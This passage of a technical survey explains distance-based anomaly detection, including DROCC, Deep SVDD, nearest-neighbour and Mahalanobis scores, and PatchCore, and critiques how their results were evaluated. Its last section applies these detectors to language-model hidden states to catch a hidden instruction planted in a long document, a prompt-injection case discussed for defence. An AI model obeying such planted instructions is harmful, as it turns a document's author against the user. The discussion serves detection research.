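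Ishaq and colleagues instead vary the size of the neighbourhoods. Their program repeatedly splits the data into smaller clusters and uses large clusters in some regions and small ones in others. Ideally, a cluster is about as wide as the layer of data it covers and contains no large empty space, much like a ball whose radius suits its part of the manifold. The program combines several anomaly scores based on these clusters. It achieved a higher AUROC than its competitors, including the k-th-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor, on 16 of 18 data sets. Its advantage comes partly from information that a one-class detector does not have, because it learned how to choose the clusters from six other data sets with known anomalies.

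## Training a classifier on generated off-manifold points

The ball rule compares pictures by the raw distance between their pixels, so it cannot learn which differences matter. A neural network can, but in one-class classification it trains only on normal examples, and it can meet many training goals on those by giving every input the same output. Deep Robust One-Class Classification (DROCC) generates artificial anomalies during training, which the network learns to reject.

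### How a one-class network collapses

The problem appears most clearly in Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. It is the neural-network version of support vector data description, the method that draws one ball around all the data. A network φ turns each example x into a list of numbers φ(x), and training minimises the average squared distance from these outputs to a fixed centre c:

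(1/n) × Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + a small penalty on large weights.

The anomaly score of a new point x is ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance from φ(x) to c. The older method fits a ball to the data, whereas Deep SVDD also changes the data's coordinates so that the data fit into a small ball.

The easiest way to bring every output close to c is to output c whatever the input. The distances are then all zero, and so is the score of every anomaly. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that three ordinary design choices permit it:

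- **A free centre:** if training can also move c, the network can set all its weights to zero, which makes its output constant, and c can move to that output.
- **Bias terms:** a bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. A network with the single output w × x + b can set w to 0 and b to c.
- **Bounded activations:** some layers apply a function that levels off, such as the sigmoid, which never exceeds 1. Large weights can push it to its limit for every input, and the limit then acts as a bias.

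Ruff and colleagues therefore fix c near the average output of the untrained network, remove the biases and use activations without an upper limit. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) object in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* that such constraints limit the model. The constraints also prevent only exact collapse. Because the loss includes no anomalies, it does not reward the network for keeping them away from c.

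The standard test treats one of CIFAR-10's ten classes as normal and pictures from the other nine as anomalies. Deep SVDD's AUROC ranged from 50.8%, which is close to guessing, when birds were the normal class to 75.9% when ships were.

### The loss and the search

DROCC trains an ordinary classifier f with two classes. Its output f(x) should be positive for normal points and negative for anomalies. Goyal and colleagues minimise

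λ‖θ‖² + Σ [ ℓ(f(x_i), 1) + μ × max ℓ(f(x̃), −1) ],

where the sum runs over the training examples x_i, and the maximum over all points x̃ in a set N_i(r) around x_i. The first term penalises large weights θ. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, ℓ(s, y) = ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when the output s has the same sign as the label y. An output of 2 costs 0.13 if the point is normal and 2.13 if it is an anomaly. The number μ sets how much the generated anomalies count.

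The set N_i(r) contains the points that are at most γr from x_i, where γ is greater than 1, but at least r from every training example, so the ball rule would call them anomalous.

Collapse no longer minimizes the loss. If μ is 1, a network that gives every point the same output has a loss of at least 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39, per example, whereas one that separates the two groups can bring the loss close to zero.

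For each batch of normal examples, training goes through these steps:

1. Add a random vector h to each example x_i, with every coordinate of h drawn from a Gaussian distribution of variance 1.
2. Move h a short step of length η in the direction in which the loss ℓ(f(x_i + h), −1) rises fastest. The point moves to where the network is more confident that it is normal.
3. Project h back into the allowed range of lengths, and repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
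4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the normal examples, with label 1, and on the generated points, with label −1 and weight μ.

The projection only changes the length of h. Suppose r is 1 and γ is 2, so lengths from 1 to 2 are allowed. A step h = (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is too short, so the projection doubles it to (0.6, 0.8), of length 1. A step of length 1.4 stays as it is. A step h = (1.8, 2.4) has length 3, which is too long, so the projection multiplies it by 2/3 to give (1.2, 1.6), of length 2.

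Training alternates between making the artificial anomalies harder to detect and teaching the network to reject them. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small malicious changes to its input, alternates in the same way. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) warns that this alternation may be unstable. Once trained, the network scores new points without the stored training examples that the ball rule requires.

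### Random steps and searched steps

Checking a generated point against every training example takes a lot of computation, so Goyal and colleagues drop that condition and require only that the point be between r and γr from x_i. The code Goyal and Jain (2020) released does the same. When the normal examples are closely spaced, the network may therefore receive the same point with both labels. For example, if the normal examples lie 0.1 apart along a line and r is 1, a point 1 away from x_i along the line coincides with the tenth example from x_i.

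Random steps rarely cause this problem, because they point almost entirely off a low-dimensional manifold. If a random vector h has the same variance in every direction, then on average a fraction d/D of its squared length is tangent to a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space. For a CIFAR-10 image, D = 3072, so a step of length 8 moves only about 0.65 along a 20-dimensional manifold.

Step 2 searches for points that the network classifies as normal. At distance r, the points that a good network is most likely to classify that way are other normal points, so a successful search could turn h towards the manifold. Goyal and colleagues say that in practice their searches did not end at normal points, and that a lower weight on the generated points guards against the few that might. But in their CIFAR-10 settings, μ is 1 for four of the ten classes, so for those classes the generated points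 count as much as the real ones.

A simpler reason the search stays off the manifold is that it barely moves the points. For nine of the ten classes, the published step length is 0.001 and the released code takes 50 steps, so the search can move a point by at most 0.05 in total. At a radius of 8, a point would have to move about 12 to get from a random direction to one along the manifold. With these settings, the search hardly differs from picking a random point at distance r.

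Goyal and colleagues nevertheless report that the search matters. When they replaced it with random points, the average AUROC over the ten classes fell from 74.2% to 69.3%, and for deer it fell from 73.6% to 56.1%. For cats, frogs and ships, the change made almost no difference. They attribute the drop to random points not coming close enough to the manifold. A total movement of 0.05 could produce such a gap only if the network's output changed very sharply over tiny distances, so the experiment may have used more steps than the released code, or the two versions may have differed in some other way. For the audio and seizure data, the steps were 0.1 long, which is large enough for the search to make a difference.

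### How small the balls are

Goyal and colleagues recommend a radius of around √D/2, after rescaling every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. They reason that random points are then about √D apart. But if the coordinates were independent, two random points would be about √(2D) apart, and each would be about √D from the mean of the data. For a CIFAR-10 picture the recommended radius is about 28, which is too large for the small ball that the manifold argument calls for. A random step of this length changes each colour value by about half a standard deviation, or an eighth of the range from black to full brightness, and makes the picture very grainy.

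The radii they actually used differ from the recommendation in both directions:

| Data | Numbers per example, D | √D/2 | Radius used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Abalone measurements | 8 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Seizure recordings | 178 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Heart rhythms (Arrhythmia) | 274 | 8.3 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 28 | 8 to 40 |
| Audio keywords | 3,136 | 28 | 16 |
| ImageNet pictures | 150,528 | 194 | 12 to 40 |

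For images they also set γ to 1, so every generated point lies at distance exactly r from its example. The classifier therefore learns to tell clean photographs of ships, for example, from the same photographs with noise added. In the test it has to tell clean photographs of ships from clean photographs of cats and lorries. The manifold argument explains why the noisy photographs are abnormal, but not why learning to reject them should help the classifier reject cats and lorries.

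Goyal and colleagues varied the radius on CIFAR-10 and found that a very large radius makes the boundary loose, so the network accepts anomalies. With a very small radius, the generated points are so close to the normal ones that the network overfits or fails to train. They call the choice of radius "very critical". Singh, Luo and Li (2021), in *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, interpret the same experiment as showing a fairly stable AUROC around a radius of 8, though they note that the best value varies by class. That stability is hard to reconcile with the radii Goyal and colleagues chose, which range from 8 for aeroplanes and cars to 40 for birds.

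The best radius is hard to find without anomalies, because held-out normal examples can be used to measure only false alarms. In Goyal and Jain's code, the CIFAR-10 script uses the test pictures, including anomalies, as its validation set and prints the AUROC after every pass through the training data. Disabled lines in the same script would have built a separate validation set of 1,000 normal pictures and 9,000 pictures from the other classes, which also assumes that the user has anomalies. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024), which applied DROCC to particle collisions, trained only on ordinary events but used known signals in validation to stabilize the AUROC and guide the choice of settings.

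Keeping the best-scoring epoch is common in this field. *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard protocol and cites DROCC among its examples. This inflates the reported score of every method that follows it. If a detector's AUROC varied independently from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 epochs would be about 2.5 points above the average.

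### Photographs, upright and turned

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from Goyal and colleagues as AUROC in per cent, with each class in turn treated as normal. The nearest-neighbour column is the ball rule applied to pixels. The last two columns are for data with added flips and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The bottom row is the average of each column.

| Normal class | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | DROCC | GEOM | DROCC, turned | GEOM, turned |
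|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 69.0 | 61.7 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| Car | 44.2 | 65.9 | 76.7 | 95.7 | 74.5 | 71.8 |
| Bird | 68.3 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| Cat | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Deer | 76.7 | 60.9 | 73.6 | 87.8 | 71.1 | 65.7 |
| Dog | 50.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 87.8 | 71.3 | 69.6 |
| Frog | 72.4 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 68.3 |
| Horse | 51.1 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 95.5 | 63.5 | 84.8 |
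| Ship | 69.1 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| Lorry | 43.3 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 91.3 | 74.0 | 85.7 |
| Average | 59.5 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 69.1 |

DROCC beats Deep SVDD on all ten classes. It also beats the ball rule by 15 points on average, although its justification rests entirely on that rule. It is slightly behind the ball rule only on birds and deer, where the ball rule does well. On cars and lorries, the ball rule does worse than guessing, which means that other pictures tend to be closer to the training pictures than new pictures of the same class are. This is probably because low-contrast pictures lie near the middle of the space, close to almost everything, like the anomalies that Chandler and Polonik placed in a hole in the data. Since pixel distance alone does so poorly, DROCC's advantage must come from the features its network learns.

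On ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, DROCC ranked first on every class except golf balls. Eight of its ten results were between 67% and 72%.

GEOM, from Golan and El-Yaniv's *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018), trains a classifier without generating anomalies. It flips, rotates and shifts each normal picture and trains a network to recognise which change was applied. A network trained on upright horses can tell when a horse is upside down, but it may not be able to tell when something else is. *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* (2020) explains that the method applies each change to a new picture and treats the picture as anomalous if the network gives a low probability to the correct change.

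On ordinary photographs, GEOM beat DROCC on every class except aeroplanes, which appear at many angles. When the data included flips and rotations, GEOM was behind on seven of the ten classes, and its average fell by 17 points while DROCC's fell by less than 3. GEOM relies on telling whether a picture has been flipped, which is impossible when the training pictures already include flips. The same weakness appeared on handwritten digits. With horizontal flips, GEOM's AUROC was 95.7% when the normal digit was 3 but 64.6% when it was 8, because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8. DROCC reached about 97% on both.

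Whether this counts against GEOM depends on the application. Most photographers hold the camera level, so a detector for ordinary photographs can reasonably use that fact, but satellite images have no usual orientation. DROCC's remaining lead on the rotated pictures is only 2.5 points on average, and GEOM is still ahead on ships, lorries and horses, with a lead of more than 21 points on horses.

### Recordings and tables of measurements

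For speech, Goyal and colleagues treated the word "Marvin" as normal and other spoken words as anomalies, with each clip represented by 98 short frames of 32 numbers. DROCC reached an AUROC of 70.2%, compared with 68.4% for Deep SVDD, 65.8% for nearest neighbours and 51.5% for an autoencoder. Its lead over Deep SVDD is about as large as the variation between runs, and a detector at 70% would be of little practical use. In detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, DROCC reached 98.2%, but another deep method reached 97.2% and nearest neighbours 91.8%, so there is little room for improvement on this task.

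The results on the three medical and biological tables are harder to interpret. They are published as F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. DROCC scored 0.78 on thyroid tests, 0.69 on heart rhythms and 0.68 on abalone, ahead of every competitor, and some competitors scored as low as 0.13. But in the code from Goyal and Jain, the F1 score measures how well the detector finds the normal cases. Half the test cases are normal, and the detector always flags the lowest-scoring 20% as abnormal, so a perfect detector scores 0.77, random guessing about 0.62 and the worst possible detector 0.46. Some published scores fall outside this range, so they cannot all come from this calculation, and the gaps between methods may partly reflect different ways of scoring them.

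### A sine wave in ten dimensions

Data with a known shape give a cleaner test. Goyal and colleagues trained DROCC on 1,000 points from a sine wave in the plane and tested it on anomalies from copies of the wave shifted up and down. With a shift of 0.2, DROCC's AUROC was 96.8%, compared with 65.9% for Deep SVDD and 57.0% for a one-class support vector machine, both of which fit one simple region around all the data. The training points covered the curve so well that the plain nearest-neighbour distance scored 100%, so a network could not improve on it here.

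Goyal and colleagues then added eight coordinates of Gaussian noise, so only two of each point's ten coordinates mattered. DROCC failed to find the wave. Two examples at the same place on the wave are now typically √(2 × 8) = 4 apart because of the noise alone, and moving one of them off the wave by 1 raises the distance only to √17, or about 4.1. A ball large enough to include normal points must therefore also include points well away from the wave. They set the radius to √10, about 3.2, and DROCC's boundary was as inaccurate as those of the methods that enclose everything.

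### Learning which coordinates matter

A second method, DROCC-LF, deals with this by using some labelled anomalies to learn a better distance. (LF refers to a low rate of false positives. The positive class here is the normal one, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepts.) It replaces the squared straight-line distance with

Σ σ_j × (x̃_j − x_j)²,

where j runs over the coordinates, and σ_j is the size of the change in the network's output for a small change in coordinate j. Training recomputes these weights after every epoch. In the ten-dimensional example, suppose that the two wave coordinates have weight 1 and the eight noise coordinates have weight 0.01. The noise then adds about 0.16 to the squared distance between two examples, while a shift of 1 off the wave adds 1. With this distance, DROCC-LF recovered the wave almost perfectly.

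The projection becomes more complicated because the points at a given weighted distance form an ellipsoid, so rescaling h no longer gives the nearest permitted point. Goyal and colleagues prove that dividing each coordinate of h by 1 + τσ_j gives the nearest point. They find τ, which is the same for all coordinates, by trying a range of values. When h is too short, τ is negative, and the coordinates with the largest weights grow the most. The generated anomalies therefore differ from normal points mainly in the coordinates that the network already uses.

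If the network wrongly ignores a coordinate, the coordinate's weight is small, the generated anomalies hardly vary along it, and training on them does not teach the network to use it. The labelled anomalies correct this only if they differ from normal cases in that coordinate.

Two experiments test the method on anomalies unlike those in training. In the first, handwritten zeros are normal and ones are the labelled anomalies, but the test also includes zeros with half their pixels erased at random. The table gives the share of intact zeros that each method accepts when it may accept at most 3% of the other pictures.

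| Method | True zeros accepted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary two-class classifier | 54% |
| DeepSAD, an extension of Deep SVDD that uses labelled anomalies | 90.9% |
| DROCC plus the ordinary loss on labelled anomalies | 98.2% |
| DROCC-LF | 99.4% |

The ordinary classifier fails because it needs only a feature that separates zeros from ones, and half-erased zeros still have that feature. Most of the improvement comes from the generated anomalies, and the learned distance adds about one point. The test also suits the method, since random erasure is a kind of pixel noise.

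The second experiment tested wake-word detection. The training set contained 1,000 recordings of the wake word and 2,000 of other words. The test added 600 clips that sound similar to the wake word, such as "mar", "arvin" and "marlin" for "Marvin", or "eleven" and "heaven" for "Seven". DROCC-LF recognised about 10% more of the true wake words than its competitors when each method could accept at most 3% or 5% of the clips without the wake word.

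This is closer to real use than the CIFAR-10 test, but the result is probably optimistic. The validation set also contained 600 near misses of the same kind, which a developer would not normally have. A speech synthesiser produced the near misses, while the wake words came from recorded speakers, so a detector might have rejected some near misses because they sounded artificial.

### Replications and successors

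Singh and colleagues ran the original code on CIFAR-10 with several normal classes at once and a fixed radius of 8. With two normal classes, the AUROC ranged from 47% to 73% across pairs, except for 84% on aeroplanes and ships, which often have similar backgrounds. With nine normal classes and one anomalous class, it ranged from 41% to 71%. Deep SVDD's ranges were similar. These runs do not repeat the original experiment, and a radius suited to aeroplanes may be wrong for other classes, but they indicate what a user could expect without tuning the radius for each case.

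One experiment compared a single DROCC detector trained on all normal classes together with separate detectors for each class, where a picture was rejected only if every detector rejected it. The single detector did better, with a range of 47% to 73% for two classes, compared with 42% to 69% for separate detectors. The ball rule would give the same result either way, because a point outside all the balls is outside the balls of each class. The DROCC network's boundary therefore depends on more than distance to the nearest example.

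Hermary and colleagues list an average of 69.9% for DROCC on CIFAR-10, about four points below the original figure. The ship class accounts for two fifths of the difference, with 62.3% against the original 80.0%. In *Perturbation Learning Based Anomaly Detection* (2022), Cai and Fan replace the search and the radius with a second network, which proposes a multiplier and an offset for each pixel value. A penalty keeps the multipliers close to 1 and the offsets close to 0, so that the generated anomalies resemble the original picture. Their method, PLAD, averages 75.1%, which is five points above the lower figure for DROCC and one point above the original, so the progress made by later methods appears larger or smaller depending on which figure is used. PLAD still needs a setting for the strength of the penalty, which has much the same effect as the radius.

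More recent methods generate anomalies in the features of a network pretrained on other images. *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Luo et al., 2024) applies DROCC's sequence of Gaussian noise, gradient ascent and projection to the features of small image regions, usually with perturbation lengths between r and 2r. The method reached an AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufacturing defects. It also pastes foreign textures onto normal images, so the score does not show how much the generated feature points contribute.

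Anomaly detection on CIFAR-10 remains unsolved. PLUME, which Hermary and colleagues proposed in 2025, averages 84.5%, ahead of 77.7% for the best competitor they compare it with. They exclude methods that rely on rotations, which exploit the fact that the photographs are upright. All the best results they know of on this benchmark come from such methods, and one of them, GEOM, already averaged 86.0% in 2018. On images of spacecraft and space debris, which have no standard orientation, PLUME scored 77% and PLAD 69%.

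In PLUME's experiments, most of the improvement seems to come from an additional loss that pulls normal features together and pushes generated ones away, rather than from how the anomalies are generated. A small classifier trained with plain Gaussian noise on the pretrained features averaged 77.5%. PLUME's learned perturbations averaged 76.8% without the additional loss and 83.4% with it. The features came from a network trained on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs include many kinds of animals and vehicles, so the network had already learned to tell apart much of what CIFAR-10 treats as anomalous.

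## Measuring distance in learned features

Most distance-based detectors now measure distance between the features a trained network computes for each input. The detection rule hardly changes. Learned features are needed because, beyond a very short range, the pixel distance between two pictures has little to do with what they show.

### Stripes and a blank patch

Suppose a camera inspects striped cloth and records a row of 100 pixels that alternate between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If the cloth moves by one pixel, all 100 coordinates change by 1, so the new picture is at a Euclidean distance of √100 = 10 from the original. If the printer fails and leaves a uniform grey of 0.5, each coordinate changes by only 0.5, and the distance is √(100 × 0.25) = 5. The picture of the faulty cloth is therefore closer to the original than the picture of the good cloth that moved.

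A ball around the stored example needs a radius of at least 10 to include the moved stripes. But no two pictures of this size can be more than 10 apart, so that ball contains every possible picture. The grey picture is exactly 5 from every picture made of pure black and white, while two random pictures of that kind are typically about 7 apart. Low-contrast pictures probably caused errors in the ball rule on CIFAR-10 in the same way.

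Pixel distance is more reliable at very short range. A picture within 0.5 of the stripes differs from them by about 0.05 per pixel, so the stripes are still easy to see. The ball rule would therefore work here if the training set contained the stripes in both positions. Real photographs vary in too many ways at once for a training set to cover every combination. For example, ten objects that can each be in 20 places have 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, arrangements.

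A better remedy is to compare images by a feature such as the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which is 1 for the stripes in either position and 0 for the grey cloth. With this feature alone, one stored example and any radius below 1 are enough to tell the stripes from the cloth. A trained network computes hundreds or thousands of features that nobody has to design by hand.

### The neighbour rule on network features

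Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe a procedure for a network that already classifies pictures:

1. Pass each training picture through the network and record the features just before the final layer, which turns them into class scores.
2. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1, and store them.
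3. Do the same with a new picture, and measure the straight-line distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector.
4. Reject the picture if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of normal pictures.

The threshold can be set without any anomalies. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets it from the k-th-neighbour distances of the stored examples. If the network was trained on those examples, using held-back normal examples is safer, because the network may place new normal pictures slightly farther from the stored ones.

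Step 2, normalisation, matters because networks tend to give unfamiliar pictures shorter feature vectors. Suppose two normal vectors have length 10 and are 60 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 10. An unfamiliar vector of length 3, at 75 degrees to one of them, is closer to that vector, at a distance of 9.7. After normalisation the distances are 1.0 and 1.2, so the unfamiliar vector is farther away. In the ImageNet experiments of Sun and colleagues, normalisation cut the miss rate by 61 percentage points. The miss rate is the share of out-of-distribution pictures (those from other sources) that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

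With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and pictures from five other collections as the test, the neighbour rule had an average miss rate of 29.2%, compared with 57.7% for a detector that uses the classifier's confidence. Its miss rate fell to 11.1% with supervised contrastive training, which teaches the network to place pictures of the same class close together. On the same features, the local outlier factor had a miss rate of 40.1%. On ImageNet, the neighbour rule's miss rate was 54.7% with ordinary training and 38.5% with contrastive training. *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies the same steps to audio and speech classifiers.

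These balls are fairly large. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues set k to 1,000, which is about the number of training pictures in one class. The score therefore measures roughly how far a picture is from a whole class, not from the few training pictures most similar to it. This also explains why they could discard 99% of the stored vectors with little effect on the miss rate, which rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. They reduced k to 10, so the ball still held the same share of the data.

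### Ellipsoids instead of balls

A ball treats all directions alike, although features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, allow for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means. The anomaly score of x, with features f(x), is the smallest value over all classes c of

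(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A point 5 from the mean along the first feature scores (5/10)² = 0.25, while a point 5 away along the second scores 25. The points with a score of 1 form an ellipse 20 long and 2 wide. With more features the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and each class has its own.

Such an ellipsoid resembles a thick layer around a flat manifold, with its long directions tangent to the manifold and its short ones normal to it. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) supports this reading, reporting that directions with little variance help detection even though they may contain nothing relevant to classification. A version that ignores the classes and uses a single mean for all the data did almost as well as the original.

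For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, Lee and colleagues' distance score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the classifier's confidence. Combining the distances from all layers and slightly altering each input raised it to 99.1%. But they chose the layer weights and other settings using 1,000 house-number pictures, which a user facing unknown anomalies would not have. They also tried tuning on artificially disturbed normal pictures, which avoids this problem.

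Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such help can inflate a result. They fitted a linear score to features of normal pictures and of pictures from other collections. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 94.5% on new pictures from a collection used in the fitting, but 74.7% on a collection left out of it. A Mahalanobis-type score without fitting reached 80.8%. On ImageNet, the fitted score's AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7%, still above the unfitted score's 89.1%. The fitted score had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation collection did not inflate the results.

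In Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the neighbour rule had a lower average miss rate than the Mahalanobis distance (29.2% against 37.9%), although the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five collections and very poor on the other two. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that feature vectors vary in length far more than the Mahalanobis method's assumptions allow, so they divided each vector by its length first. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five collections, this cut the method's average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, while the neighbour rule missed 48.9%. On a contrastively trained network like the one Sun and colleagues used, the Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% before normalisation and 44.5% after it, against 47.0% for the neighbour rule. Part of the neighbour rule's early lead may therefore have come from normalisation.

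### Patches for factory inspection

A scratch on a metal part covers few pixels and may hardly change features that describe the whole picture. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) therefore compare small patches in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. Their method, PatchCore, passes pictures of faultless parts through a network trained on ImageNet and takes a grid of vectors from its middle layers, one for each patch. It averages each vector with its neighbours in the grid and stores the results. The basic score of a new picture is the largest distance from any of its patch vectors to the nearest stored vector, so a single defective patch can give the whole picture a high score.

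*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports 784 patch vectors per picture, or about 200,000 for a typical category of 200 to 300 pictures. Using patches makes sampling much easier because the detector has hundreds of times as many examples, and because small regions of similar parts probably vary in fewer ways than whole pictures do.

To save time and memory, PatchCore keeps only some of the vectors. It repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already kept, which limits how far any original vector can be from its nearest kept one. Keeping 1% of the vectors gave an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 99.1% when keeping 25%.

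PatchCore also raises the score when the nearest stored patch is isolated, on the reasoning that a rare normal patch is weak evidence that the new one is normal. The local outlier factor instead lowers the score, since wide gaps are expected in a sparse region, and neither adjustment can be right for all data.

The AUROC figures are for MVTec AD, a collection of manufacturing defects in 15 categories. Using several networks at once raised the AUROC to 99.6%. With a single network, the method misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test pictures, but Roth and colleagues chose the threshold using the correct answers. The method may also miss a defect such as two screws where there should be one, because every patch can look normal unless the patches are large enough to cover both screws.

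Detectors from 2025 and 2026 often keep this design but use newer networks. *ProCon* (2026) trains nothing and stores 1% to 5% of the patch vectors from a fixed network. *SubspaceAD* (2026) stores no patches and measures how far each new patch lies from a flat subspace fitted to normal patches. It reaches 99.2% on MVTec AD, compared with 99.5% for AnomalyDINO, a neighbour method that stores patches. In these features, the normal patches of one product apparently lie close to a flat surface, so there is little curvature for small balls to follow.

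MVTec AD now leaves little room for improvement unless normal examples are scarce. With only a few normal pictures per category, *VerdictAD* (2026) lists PatchCore at 83.4% and AnomalyDINO at 96.6%. Even with good features, neighbour distance is not the best choice for every product. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares nine methods on identical features, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Neighbour distance scored 0.999 on bottles but 0.936 on cables, where a method that learns to remove noise from normal features scored 0.974.

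### Objects that resemble the known ones

Results on ImageNet are much more uneven. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on an accurate recent network. The best detector for each collection had a miss rate of 1.2% on photographs of plants and 16.9% on NINCO, whose makers had removed pictures that showed ImageNet classes.

They also built a harder test from errors in ImageNet. Human annotators found 655 pictures in its validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class. The best detector missed 65.0% of these pictures. The largest network they tried, with 6.7 billion parameters, missed 64.4%. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were best on six of the eight networks. A user would probably do worse, because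 picking the best of the 21 detectors requires knowing the anomalies.

### What the change of space costs

A network discards most of the information in a picture. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, while the network in the experiments of Sun and colleagues has 2,048 features. Any picture can therefore be changed slightly in at least 148,480 independent directions without changing any feature to first order. If the data manifold has only a few hundred dimensions, almost all of these directions lead off it. A picture can lie off the manifold and still have the features of a normal one, and no detector that uses only those features can tell the two apart. The strange pictures that CLIP confidently matched to ordinary captions are a related case.

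Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance also often accepts very simple inputs as normal, such as black or single-colour pictures, because they produce weak responses and short feature vectors. On three networks, it failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with artificial images, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of the images. It failed none after the feature vectors were normalised. Sun and colleagues prove that their neighbour rule matches the best decision one can make from an estimated density, but they assume that unfamiliar inputs spread evenly over the regions where normal ones are rare, and a network may place them elsewhere.

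What a network should ignore depends on the task. The average difference between neighbouring pixels reveals unprinted cloth but not stripes printed one pixel too far to the left. Roth and colleagues avoid the last layers of their network because those layers are specialised for ImageNet's classes. For surveillance video, which looks more like ImageNet photographs, they use deeper layers.

Sometimes the features contain the necessary information but the score doesn't use it. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested networks that match pictures to text. When the detector used only the names of ImageNet's classes, the lowest miss rate on the 655 pictures was 71.8%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects as alternatives, one of these networks missed only 6.0%. With names generated by a language model, which a real user could obtain, the miss rate was 51.3%. For these networks, a better list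 of names would help more than better features.

Distance methods assume that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the normal data's manifold in feature space (*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, 2026). That manifold depends on the network as much as on the data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 networks that had the same design and training pictures but were trained with different methods. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two pictures, compress the features, so normal and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. Detectors based on distances got worse by less than those based on class scores.

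One can also learn the feature space from the dataset being checked for anomalies. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Nonlinear Manifold Learning*, Yousefpour, Shishehbor and colleagues (2023) place each example on a two-dimensional map, with similar examples close together. They then split the map into two clusters and call the smaller one anomalous. This method doesn't need features from a model trained on other data, but it always labels some examples anomalous, even when none are.

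### Hidden states of language models

The same procedure works in principle for text. One runs normal texts through a language model, stores a hidden-state vector for each, and scores a new text by its distance to the stored vectors. Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances between prompts change from layer to layer, so the user has to choose one layer and use it throughout.

The user also has to decide how to combine many tokens into one score. Suppose someone hides a 20-token instruction in a 1,000-token document, and each of those 20 tokens has a hidden state shifted by 10 in the same direction. Averaging the hidden states over the document shrinks the shift to 0.2, which a detector could easily miss. Taking the largest distance of any single token, as PatchCore does with patches, would preserve the full shift. But if each normal token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding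 the threshold, about 10% of normal 1,000-token documents would raise a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate constant, the threshold would have to rise with the length of the text.

The Mahalanobis distance requires many example texts. Hidden states often have 4,096 coordinates, but 1,000 texts vary in at most 999 directions around their mean, so the covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions and cannot be inverted. Adding a little variance in every direction makes it invertible. Another option is to keep only the directions with the most variance, but the anomaly may lie outside them. The neighbour rule does not need the matrix, but a few coordinates with large values can dominate it more easily.

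Distance in hidden states may also reflect differences that are irrelevant to whether an input is an attack. If a customer-service program has only English examples, an ordinary complaint in Portuguese could be far from all of them, while an English request for another customer's address could be close to many. Examples of known attacks could help find the directions that matter, but Lee and Kang's result on images is a reason for caution. A detector fitted to one collection of attacks should be tested on a different collection before anyone relies on it.

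## Off the manifold, improbable, or from another source

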